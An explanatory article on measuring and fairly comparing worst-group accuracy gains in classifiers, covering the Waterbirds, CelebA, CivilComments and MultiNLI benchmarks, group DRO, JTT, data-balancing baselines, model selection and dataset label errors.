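# Testing claimed gains in worst-group accuracy: simple baselines, model selection and fair reporting

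## What worst-group accuracy is and how gains in it are claimed

Worst-group accuracy is a score for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs or online comments into classes. To compute it, an evaluator divides the test examples into groups, measures accuracy on each group separately and keeps the lowest figure. The score matters when a high average hides poor accuracy on some rare kind of example. Since 2019 machine-learning researchers have published many training methods meant to raise it, some with claimed gains of well over ten points. Researchers dispute how much of these gains is real, and the answer depends heavily on how the methods are compared. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that just balancing the training data did about as well as more elaborate methods on most of the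 standard tests.

### A classifier that reads the background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for training networks to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. The images were made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly.

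Real networks use both the bird and the background. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) reported the test accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way. It was 99.3% for landbirds over land and 96.3% for waterbirds over water, but only 73.3% for landbirds over water and 72.6% for waterbirds over land. A network that used only the background would have scored close to zero on the last two groups, so this one had learned something about birds, but its lower accuracy on those groups shows that it also relied on the background.

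The *class* y is the label to predict, here waterbird or landbird. The *attribute* a is a second property of each example, here the background. A *group* g is one combination of class and attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A *spurious correlation* is a link between attribute and class that holds in the training data but not in every group. A *minority group* is one with few training examples, usually one where the correlation fails, such as waterbirds over land.

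Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts the same, so a group with 1% of the examples carries 1% of the weight. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) ignores group size altogether:

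WGA(f) = min over g of P( f(x) = y | example belongs to g )

On a test set, the probability becomes the fraction of a group's examples that the model gets right. For the network above, WGA is 72.6%. Because the formula takes a minimum, WGA changes only when the worst group's accuracy changes. The worst group can differ between models.

Papers usually print a second number beside it, "average accuracy", and that name can mislead. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the Waterbirds test set, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. A plain count of correct answers would then describe a different mixture of images from the one the network trained on. They therefore weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training data:

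average accuracy = Σ share(g) × accuracy(g)

The shares are roughly 73% for landbirds over land, 22% for waterbirds over water, 4% for landbirds over water and 1% for waterbirds over land. Applying the formula to the four accuracies above gives 97.3%, the average that Liu and colleagues report. Unweighted accuracy on the test images would be about 86%. Because of the weights, losing one point on landbirds over land lowers the average by more than gaining fifty points on waterbirds over land raises it. When a method raises WGA and average accuracy drops slightly, the drop mostly reflects lower accuracy on the easiest group.

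### The four standard datasets

Most comparisons use some or all of four datasets, which are still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The worst groups given below are those of the ERM models that Liu and colleagues trained. For Waterbirds, as above, the worst group is waterbirds over land.

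CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces. The task is to classify whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. Blond men are by far the rarest group and the one with the lowest accuracy. ERM classified 47.2% of them correctly, compared with 89.1% of blond women.

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", words that are common in the contradictions because of how the dataset's makers collected the sentences. Three classes and two attribute values give six groups. The worst group is often the smallest training group, but here the smallest is entailment with a negation word, and ERM did worst on neutral pairs with a negation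 word, at 67.9%. *UNMASK* (2026) also finds that group the hardest, on one of the dataset's original development sets.

The task in CivilComments is to classify comments on online articles as toxic or non-toxic. The attribute records which of eight identities a comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black or White. The usual version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data unlike their training data. It scores toxic and non-toxic comments separately for each identity, which makes 16 groups. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. ERM was less accurate on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones for seven of the eight identities, and equally accurate on both for the eighth, Black. Its worst group was toxic comments mentioning Christians, at 57.4%. The worry behind the dataset is the opposite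 error, that a classifier will flag harmless comments because they name a minority. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists CivilComments as an example of class imbalance, and Waterbirds as one of spurious correlation.

### Group DRO: train on the worst group

Two methods serve as reference points for nearly everything later. The older, group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, changes what training minimizes. Write L(f, g) for the average loss on the training examples of group g. Group DRO looks for the model that solves

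min over f of max over g of L(f, g)

so that only the worst-off group counts at any moment. This requires *group labels*, annotations saying which group an example belongs to, for the whole training set.

Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight q(g) for every group. At each step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group, computes the loss, and multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the network on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight. Suppose η is 0.01, the usual setting, and one group's loss stays at 2 while another's stays at 0.1. After a hundred draws from each, the first group's weight has grown nearly sevenfold relative to the second's. As the network improves on the first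 group, that group's loss falls and its weight stops growing.

Group DRO differs from fixing the weights in advance, for example by making every group count equally. Its weights depend on how hard each group is, and groups of the same size can differ in difficulty. For convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with no misleading local dips, some fixed set of weights would lead to the same model. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points in which no fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution.

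Much of their paper deals with a weakness of the method. A large network can fit every training example, and once the loss is near zero on every group, there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, their group DRO model for CelebA got every training group right but scored 41.1% on the worst group at test time, the same as ERM. It had fitted the few blond men in the training set without learning enough to classify new ones reliably.

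Preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly helped. Sagawa and colleagues raised the ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Group DRO then reached 86.7% and 84.6% accuracy on the worst test groups. ERM under the same penalties fell to 37.8% and 21.3%, because a model that has to make some errors keeps its average loss low by making them on the rare group. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it worked for MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty did not help. A further adjustment adds C/√n(g) to each group's loss, where n(g) is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This gives small groups extra priority because models overfit them more, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

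The original claim for group DRO was that it improved WGA by 10 to 40 percentage points. In the paper's final comparison, which searched over penalties and stopping points for ERM as well, ERM scored 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. Group DRO scored 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, gains of about 28, 41 and 11 points. These figures are from 2019, and later work has raised the ERM scores considerably.

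### JTT: let a first model find the hard examples

Annotating every training example with its group takes a lot of work. For CivilComments, annotators must check each comment for mentions of eight identities. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the mistakes of a first model instead of these annotations.

The first model is an ordinary ERM network that trains for only T epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). The idea is that a network stopped early has picked up the easy shortcut and little else, so it should fail where the shortcut fails. Every training example it misclassifies goes into an *error set* E. A second network then trains from the start on the same data, with each example in E counting λ times:

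λ × Σ (loss on examples in E) + Σ (loss on all other examples)

In practice, this means repeating the examples in the error set λ times in every epoch, so with λ = 1 the method is ERM again. Liu and colleagues settled on T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for the two text datasets. The error set stays fixed once the first model has produced it. When they recomputed it every 20 epochs on Waterbirds, WGA fell from 86.7% to 72.1%.

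On Waterbirds, JTT's error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds over land, the group it is meant to catch. That group made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. But a little over half of the error set, calculated from the published figures, consisted of waterbirds over water, for which the background is a good clue. Liu and colleagues suspect that these images were included because waterbirds of any kind are the rarer class, at 23% of the training images. Removing them from the error set lowered WGA from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT therefore shifts the balance between classes as well as between groups, and a good part of its effect on this dataset may come from the shift between classes.

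Liu and colleagues report that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO without group labels in training. JTT still uses group labels on a smaller validation set, where they chose T, λ, the learning rate and the penalty by the final model's WGA.

### Who gets to see the group labels

That last step is called *model selection*, the choice of hyperparameters (values such as T or the penalty, which training does not learn) and of the stopping point, based on results on validation data. The *selection rule* is the validation quantity to be maximized, such as average accuracy or WGA. Group labels can therefore enter a method at two points, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 algorithms separately in each of the three settings that matter in practice.

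The hardest case is having no group labels at all, because nobody can then compute WGA even on the validation set. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) propose a method called uLA. They first train an image network without any labels, fit a simple linear classifier on top, and use its predictions as a proxy for the missing attribute. While training the final network, they add to each class's score the logarithm of how often that class occurs with the proxy's value, so that the network only has to learn what the proxy doesn't explain. They leave this term out at test time. They also use the proxy to select models. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains twin classifiers, each on a random half of the data, to reproduce each other's confident mistakes, which drives both toward the shortcut. It then uses their mistakes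 to sort all the training and validation examples into inferred groups, on which a method like group DRO can run.

| Group labels available in | What they are for | Example method |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | The training objective and model selection | Group DRO |
| Validation only | Model selection | JTT |
| Neither | Nothing; a proxy has to replace them | uLA |

When group labels are missing, Yang and colleagues select models by *worst-class accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any class. Computing it requires only the ordinary labels.

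The middle row of the table covers two kinds of method. Some use the validation labels only to choose between finished models. Others use them to fit part of the model, as deep feature reweighting (DFR) does when it refits a trained network's last layer on group-balanced held-out data. Both kinds can truthfully be described as using no group labels in training, even though the labels directly affect the weights that the second kind learns.

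The results in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) are a fairly typical example of how gains in worst-group accuracy are now claimed. The method refits the last layer on group-labelled validation data. The main table sorts 13 earlier methods, including plain ERM, by their access to group labels. ProME averages 87.0% worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access. Its lead over that method is 0.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.3 on CelebA and 7.0 on CivilComments, so nearly three quarters of the average gain comes from CivilComments. The figures for all the earlier methods come from previous publications, each with its own training and tuning, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the comparisons "reported rather than controlled".

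### How a claimed gain can mislead

A claimed gain is the WGA of the new method minus the WGA of another method on some dataset, after someone has picked which trained model to score for each. Even when the difference is calculated correctly, the conclusion drawn from it can be wrong.

The simplest problem is a weak baseline. If researchers try fifty settings for their method but run ERM once with the defaults, or copy an ERM figure from an older paper, the reader can't tell how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from tuning. ERM may also be too weak a baseline by itself. Balancing the classes takes a line or two of code and no group labels, and a method that can't beat this has little to recommend it, even if it does much better than plain ERM.

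The dataset may also let a method raise WGA without doing what it is supposed to do. Authors generally present a rise in WGA as evidence that their model relies less on the spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, though, waterbirds are both the rarer class and the class containing the worst group. A method that made the network more likely to answer "waterbird" on any background could raise WGA without changing how much the network uses the background. The gain on that benchmark would be real, but it would carry over badly to a problem with balanced classes and a strong shortcut.

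The selection rule is the easiest of these to overlook, because it is often in an appendix or not reported at all. Training produces a different model at every epoch and hyperparameter setting, and these models can differ widely in worst-group accuracy while barely differing in average accuracy. Choosing among them by validation WGA uses group labels, even if the training objective does not. If one method is selected this way and the baseline by average accuracy, the comparison partly reflects the difference in selection rules. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) addresses this by giving every method group labels for the final selection, including those designed to work without them. That treats the methods equally, but it does not show how the label-free ones would perform when no group labels are available, which is the setting they were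 designed for.

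## Counting classes and groups in the standard datasets before comparing methods

A method can raise worst-group accuracy by weakening a spurious correlation, making up for a rare class, or both. Group counts show how much a method could gain in each way on a given dataset, and getting them takes a few minutes and no training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for every group in all four standard datasets. The table below uses these counts with one correction. For CivilComments, it uses a simplified version with four groups, where the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

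| Dataset | Class (training count, share) | Attribute | Training | Share | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird (3,682, 76.8%) | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| | | Water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird (1,113, 23.2%) | Land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| | | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Not blond (138,503, 85.1%) | Female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
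| | | Male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | Blond (24,267, 14.9%) | Female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | | Male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
| CivilComments | Non-toxic (238,523, 88.7%) | No identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| | | Identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | Toxic (30,515, 11.3%) | No identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| | | Identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 | 8,769 |
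| MultiNLI | Contradiction (68,656, 33.3%) | No negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | | Negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | Entailment (68,897, 33.4%) | No negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | | Negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 | 886 |
| | Neutral (68,622, 33.3%) | No negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | | Negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 | 1,148 |

Hill and colleagues list 2,225 images for each of the two landbird test groups in Waterbirds, but the number should be 2,255. Their figure would make a test set of 5,734 images, while 2,255 gives the 5,794 that Yang and colleagues count.

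### Which Waterbirds group is which

Idrissi and colleagues print a similar table with a more serious error. It lists 3,498 waterbirds over water and 56 landbirds over water, but these images are 3,498 landbirds over land and 56 waterbirds over land. The table swaps both the birds and the backgrounds in all four Waterbirds cells.

The double exchange is hard to notice because the totals stay the same and 95% of each kind of bird still appears over its usual background. Yang and colleagues list only the sizes of the largest and smallest groups, 3,498 and 56, which fit either reading. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, name waterbirds on land as the smallest group and give its size as 56, which settles the question. The choice of species also supports this, since the waterbird class consists of seabirds and waterfowl, and every other bird in the collection counts as a landbird.

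The slip probably did not affect the accuracies that Idrissi and colleagues report, since balancing works the same whatever the classes are called. But a reader who relied on the table would think waterbirds make up 77% of the images, when they make up 23%.

### Four kinds of shift and how to measure them

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the mix of examples can change between training and test. They treat an input x as a set of core features, such as the bird itself, plus an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

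P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the bird, which should hold anywhere. The second is the evidence from the background, and the third is how common the class is. A model that learns the second and third factors from its training data will make mistakes on test data where they differ.

A *spurious correlation* distorts the second factor because, in training only, an attribute value is much more common in one class than overall. *Attribute imbalance* means that some attribute values are much rarer than others in the training data, even within a class. *Class imbalance* distorts the third factor because some classes are much rarer than others. In the remaining case, which Yang and colleagues call *attribute generalization*, the test data contain attributes absent from the training data. They created an example from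 NICO++, an image collection with 60 classes and six settings such as grass and rock, by removing from the training set every combination of class and setting with fewer than 75 images. None of the four standard datasets has such unseen groups.

Yang and colleagues measure class imbalance with entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where p(y) is the share of examples in class y. Dividing entropy by the logarithm of the number of classes gives *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when every example has the same class and 1 when all classes are equally common. The same calculation works for the attribute.

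For spurious correlation they use *mutual information*, the amount that knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. It equals I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A,Y), where H(A,Y) is the entropy of the groups. The normalized version is

2 I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y))

and it is 0 when attribute and class are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

With logarithms to base 2, the Waterbirds training counts give H(Y) = 0.78, H(A) = 0.82 and H(A,Y) = 1.07. The mutual information is 0.54 and the normalized value 0.67. In CelebA, H(Y) = 0.61, H(A) = 0.98 and H(A,Y) = 1.50, so the mutual information is only 0.08 and the normalized value 0.11. With two classes the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes is 1, so the normalized class entropies are also 0.78 and 0.61. These agree with the values that Yang and colleagues publish:

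| Dataset | Normalized mutual information | Normalized entropy of attribute | Normalized entropy of class | Kinds of shift, according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
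| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute imbalance |

A recalculation can go wrong because of the logarithm base or, more seriously, the coding of the attribute. Yang and colleagues also publish the mutual information before normalization, 0.37 for Waterbirds, but they calculate it with natural logarithms and their entropies with base 2. Combining the two gives a normalized value of 0.46 instead of 0.67. Idrissi and colleagues describe the Waterbirds attribute as whether the bird appears in its natural habitat. Coding it that way produces the same four groups, but 95% of each class is then "in habitat", and the mutual information is almost zero.

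On these measures, CelebA looks much more like a problem of class imbalance than Waterbirds does. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right, while one that always predicted "landbird" would get 77%. In CelebA, a classifier that used only gender could do no better than the 85% from always predicting "not blond", because most of the women are not blond either.

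But mutual information averages over all examples, while worst-group accuracy depends on one small group, so it helps to look at the odds for that group. In CelebA, people without blond hair outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, which is the class imbalance. Among men the ratio is 48 to 1, so gender multiplies the odds against "blond" by another 8.4. For a waterbird over land, the class imbalance contributes a factor of 3.3 and the background a factor of 19, so the background is clearly the bigger obstacle in Waterbirds. In CelebA the two obstacles are of similar size, and gender is if anything the larger one for blond men. The correlation therefore matters in CelebA despite the value of 0.11.

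MultiNLI is another dataset where the average obscures a strong association. The mutual information is low because only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, but 76% of those pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. Learning this shortcut can therefore help a model predict the label, even though it seldom applies.

### What class balancing does to the rare groups

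Class balancing equalizes the class frequencies but leaves the attribute's frequencies within each class unchanged. Methods include discarding examples from the larger classes, sampling the rarer classes more often, and giving their loss more weight. In each case, a group's new share is its share within its class divided by the number of classes. Blond men are 5.7% of blond people, so with two balanced classes they make up 2.9% of the training data.

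| Group | Share before | Share after class balancing | Examples left if the larger classes are cut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% | 1,387 of 1,387 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds over land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 56 of 56 |
| Waterbirds, landbirds over water | 3.8% | 2.5% | about 56 of 184 |
| CivilComments, toxic without identity | 4.7% | 20.9% | 12,731 of 12,731 |
| MultiNLI, entailment with negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 1,515 of 1,521 |

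Balancing the classes more than triples the share of blond men without using gender labels. Men without blond hair still outnumber them 8.4 to 1, so most of the correlation between hair colour and gender still has to be removed. Balancing even raises CelebA's normalized mutual information from 0.11 to 0.20, because the correlation shows up more clearly when blond people are half of the data.

In Waterbirds, class balancing doubles the share of waterbirds over land but cuts the share of landbirds over water by a third, because landbirds are the common class. Subsampling, which balances the classes by discarding images, removes about 128 of the 184 images of landbirds over water. Hill and colleagues blame this loss for the harm that class subsampling does on Waterbirds. Reweighting produces the same shares but keeps all 184 images, so anyone comparing methods has to state which kind of class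 balancing they used.

MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so class balancing has almost no effect there. The dataset can still serve as a check, because if a supposedly class-balanced run differs a lot from plain ERM, something other than the class shares has changed.

Group balancing goes further and makes all groups equal in size, but subsampling every group to the size of the smallest discards most of the data. Waterbirds shrinks from 4,795 images to 224, CelebA from 162,770 to 5,548 and MultiNLI from 206,175 pairs to 9,126. CivilComments, with four groups, keeps 50,924 of its 269,038 comments. A "group-balanced" training set can therefore have 56 examples per group, as in Waterbirds, or more than 12,000, as in CivilComments. The next section covers the accuracy of models trained on these reduced sets.

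### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Some of the birds in Waterbirds have the wrong class. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, name three land species that the dataset labels as waterbirds: the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. They credit the discovery to Asgari and colleagues' 2022 work on MaskTune. The errors probably came from a text search for "tern", which is on Sagawa and colleagues' list of waterbirds and also matches part of "Western" and "Eastern".

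The error explains an odd result in Jo and colleagues' experiments. They built a harder version of the dataset, in which the waterbirds over land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test time. Group DRO should have done worse on it, but its worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 90.6% on the original. They had corrected the three species' labels in the harder version but not in the original. When they corrected the original too, group DRO scored 94.1% on it, which was higher than on the harder version, as expected.

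Group DRO's 3.5-point rise from the label correction is large for this benchmark. It is more than twice the range on the original labels, where the five methods in Jo and colleagues' comparison that use group labels in training all score between 89.2% and 90.8%. The correction also increases the claimed gain of Jo and colleagues' own method over group DRO from 0.2 points to 1.0.

The wrong labels probably also limit the highest possible score. Waterbirds has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so three mislabelled species would account for roughly 7% of everything labelled "waterbird". If they are spread evenly over the groups, a classifier that recognized every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds over land. A model can exceed that only by learning the errors, which is possible because the same species are mislabelled in the training set.

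Label errors can also change which method performs best, because methods differ in how much they rely on hard examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* flipped 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9% for group DRO. That method puts more weight on groups with high loss, and a mislabelled image tends to have a high loss. The paper's own method, which weights images by their similarity to a small reference set with known groups, fell only from 90.9% to 89.4%. The real errors in Waterbirds are three mislabelled species rather than random flips, so these figures do not predict their effect, but they are a reason to distrust close rankings on the dataset.

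Most published results, including those of Hill and colleagues, use the original labels. Either version is defensible, but scores from the two do not belong in the same column of a results table.

### Splits and versions that do not match

In CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the groups have nearly the same shares in the training, validation and test sets. In Waterbirds, however, the two minority groups make up 5% of the training images but half of the validation and test images. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a typical application would have a skewed validation set, which makes tuning harder and noisier. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same group shares as the training set, only about 14 of its 1,199 images would show waterbirds over land, and misclassifying one more of them would lower that group's accuracy by about seven points.

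The balanced validation set also helps methods that claim to use no group labels. A plain average over its images gives the two minority groups half the weight. Someone who selects models by that average benefits from group information without looking at any group labels, because Sagawa and colleagues used that information to build the set. Weighting the groups by their training shares removes the advantage but requires the group labels.

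Something similar happens when a method fits part of the model on held-out data. Hill and colleagues note that earlier work on last-layer retraining used half of the Waterbirds validation set. In their own experiments, they instead hold out 20% of the training set, which keeps the original skew. A last layer retrained on the validation images learns from data in which the background no longer predicts the class, and the gain may come from that alone.

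The original MultiNLI release put about 90% of the examples in the training set and kept the test labels private, so outsiders could not compute test accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues pooled and shuffled the training and development sets, then split them into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The counts in the table are for this version. A score on one of the original development sets, such as *UNMASK* reports, comes from different examples and usually from a model trained on more data.

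Papers divide CivilComments into different groups. The four-group version assigns every comment to exactly one group. The 16-group version covers only comments that mention an identity, and its training groups range from 1,003 toxic comments about "other religions" to 31,282 non-toxic comments that mention women. According to Hill and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues use the four-group version and Liu and colleagues use the 16-group version. But Idrissi and colleagues mention the four groups only for training group DRO, so a single paper may use different groups for training and testing.

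The choice between the 4-group and 16-group versions affects the score, and neither score can be converted into the other. A model can do well on toxic comments that mention identities overall but badly on those that mention one particular religion, and only the 16-group version would show this. But that version leaves out toxic comments that mention no identity, which may have the lowest accuracy of the four groups.

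Yang and colleagues appear to use another variant. They report 148,304 training examples, although the dataset has 269,038 training comments and only 108,121 of them mention an identity. Their figure equals the sum of the 16 overlapping training groups, and their validation figure, 24,278, equals the sum of the validation groups. They evidently drop the comments without identities and count each of the others once for every identity it mentions. As a result, 17.6% of their training examples are toxic, compared with 11.3% in the full set, and the normalized class entropy is 0.67 instead of 0.51.

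### What to check and record before training

The counts should come from the files that the training code will read, after all filtering, and not from a paper. If they differ from the table above, the cause is usually a different version of the dataset. Totals can match even when group names are exchanged, as happened with Waterbirds. The quickest way to check that the group of 56 contains waterbirds over land is to open ten of its images.

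For each dataset, the record should give the group counts in all three splits, the coding of the attribute and the version of the labels. For Waterbirds, it should state whether the three land species have been moved to the landbird class, and in which splits. For CivilComments, it should name the groups used in training, model selection and testing, and state whether comments that mention several identities appear more than once. If a method fits weights on held-out data, the record should also give the source of those data and each group's share of them.

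Recording what the new method is supposed to correct, and the odds against the smallest group before and after class balancing, also helps. On CelebA, a method can reduce those odds from 48:1 to 8.4:1 merely by favouring the rarer class. MultiNLI has no rarer class, so a gain there needs another explanation.

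## Running the simple baselines a new method must beat

The simplest way to handle unbalanced data is to balance it and then train as usual. A new method has to do better than that to justify its extra complexity. Idrissi and colleagues defined four balancing baselines and compared them with plain ERM, JTT and group DRO. Their results are the main evidence that balancing, which takes only a few lines of code, can achieve much of what more elaborate methods do.

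### Five procedures

All five baselines minimize the ordinary average loss and differ only in the examples they feed to the network. ERM uses the training data unchanged. SUBY, or subsampling by class, discards random examples from the larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest. SUBG does the same with groups. Both discard examples only once, before training.

RWY and RWG, the reweighting versions, keep all the data but change how often training draws each example. With K classes and n(y) examples in class y, RWY draws each example of that class with probability

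1 / (K × n(y))

With G groups and n(g) examples in group g, RWG draws each example in group g with probability 1 / (G × n(g)). Each mini-batch, the set of examples used for one update of the network, then has equal numbers from every class or group on average. Rare examples therefore repeat often. In CelebA, one epoch of RWG makes 162,770 draws, a quarter of them from each group, so on average each blond man appears about 29 times and each woman without blond hair 0.57 times.

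| Baseline | Labels needed in training | CelebA images available | Blond men as a share of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Class | 162,770 | 0.9% |
| SUBY | Class | 48,534 | 2.9% |
| RWY | Class | 162,770 | 2.9% |
| SUBG | Class and group | 5,548 | 25% |
| RWG | Class and group | 162,770 | 25% |

Some researchers reweight by multiplying the loss of rare examples instead of drawing them more often. The two are equivalent on average but can behave differently in practice. Names also vary between papers ("downsampling", "subsetting", "upsampling", "upweighting").

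ERM counts as a baseline only if it is tuned. It should start from the same pretrained network as the new method, be tuned over as many hyperparameter settings and use the same model selection rule.

### The 2021 comparison

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned the image network ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each of seven methods on each dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (the ℓ2 penalty), batch size and any method-specific settings, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 7,000 training runs. They trained for 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets, and chose the settings and the epoch by validation WGA. Computing validation WGA requires group labels, so even the methods that train without group labels used them for model selection. The next section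 covers how much those methods lose when model selection can't use group labels.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 74.1 |
| RWY | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 76.2 |
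| SUBY | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 69.6 |
| RWG | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 |
| SUBG | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 80.5 |

The figures are test WGA, with the standard deviation over five runs. SUBG comes within 1.7 points of group DRO on average, using 224 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 on CelebA. RWY averages 2.1 points more than JTT, and a later section covers this comparison.

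The ERM row may matter most to someone reading older papers. In the 2019 paper that introduced group DRO, ERM scored 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, and here it scores 85.5% and 79.7%. Group DRO's scores fell by less than five points, but its lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7.2 on CelebA. Tuning may not explain all of this, because the two studies differ in more than how they tuned ERM. Still, a new method that beats the 2019 ERM score on Waterbirds by 20 points would score below the 2021 ERM result.

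Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods using the Alexander–Govern test, which checks whether several means could all be equal, even when some methods' results vary more between runs than others'. They tested methods that use group labels in training separately from those that don't, at the 5% level. They report that the methods generally perform similarly, except that SUBY is worse than the others on CivilComments and group DRO is better than the others on MultiNLI.

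That summary slightly overstates how well ERM does. A test of this kind can show that the means are not all equal, but not which method differs. On CivilComments, ERM is 6.2 points below RWY, about three times ERM's standard deviation. Repeating the test from the published figures for ERM, JTT and RWY alone still rejects equal means (p below 0.01), so class reweighting does help on CivilComments. On the other datasets, five runs per method can easily be too few to detect a real difference, particularly on CelebA, where JTT's standard deviation is 7.7 points.

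The balancing baselines also save time, mainly by shortening each epoch. Idrissi and colleagues report typical epoch times of 5 minutes for SUBG, 19 for SUBY, 33 for RWG, 39 for ERM, RWY and group DRO, and 74 for JTT. But an epoch of SUBG covers far fewer examples, so it may need more epochs. On Waterbirds, the selected SUBG model had trained for 175 epochs, or roughly 39,000 images, and the selected group DRO model for 6 epochs, or roughly 29,000 images, so SUBG had no advantage. On CelebA, SUBG needed about 45,000 images, compared with 2.5 million for group DRO.

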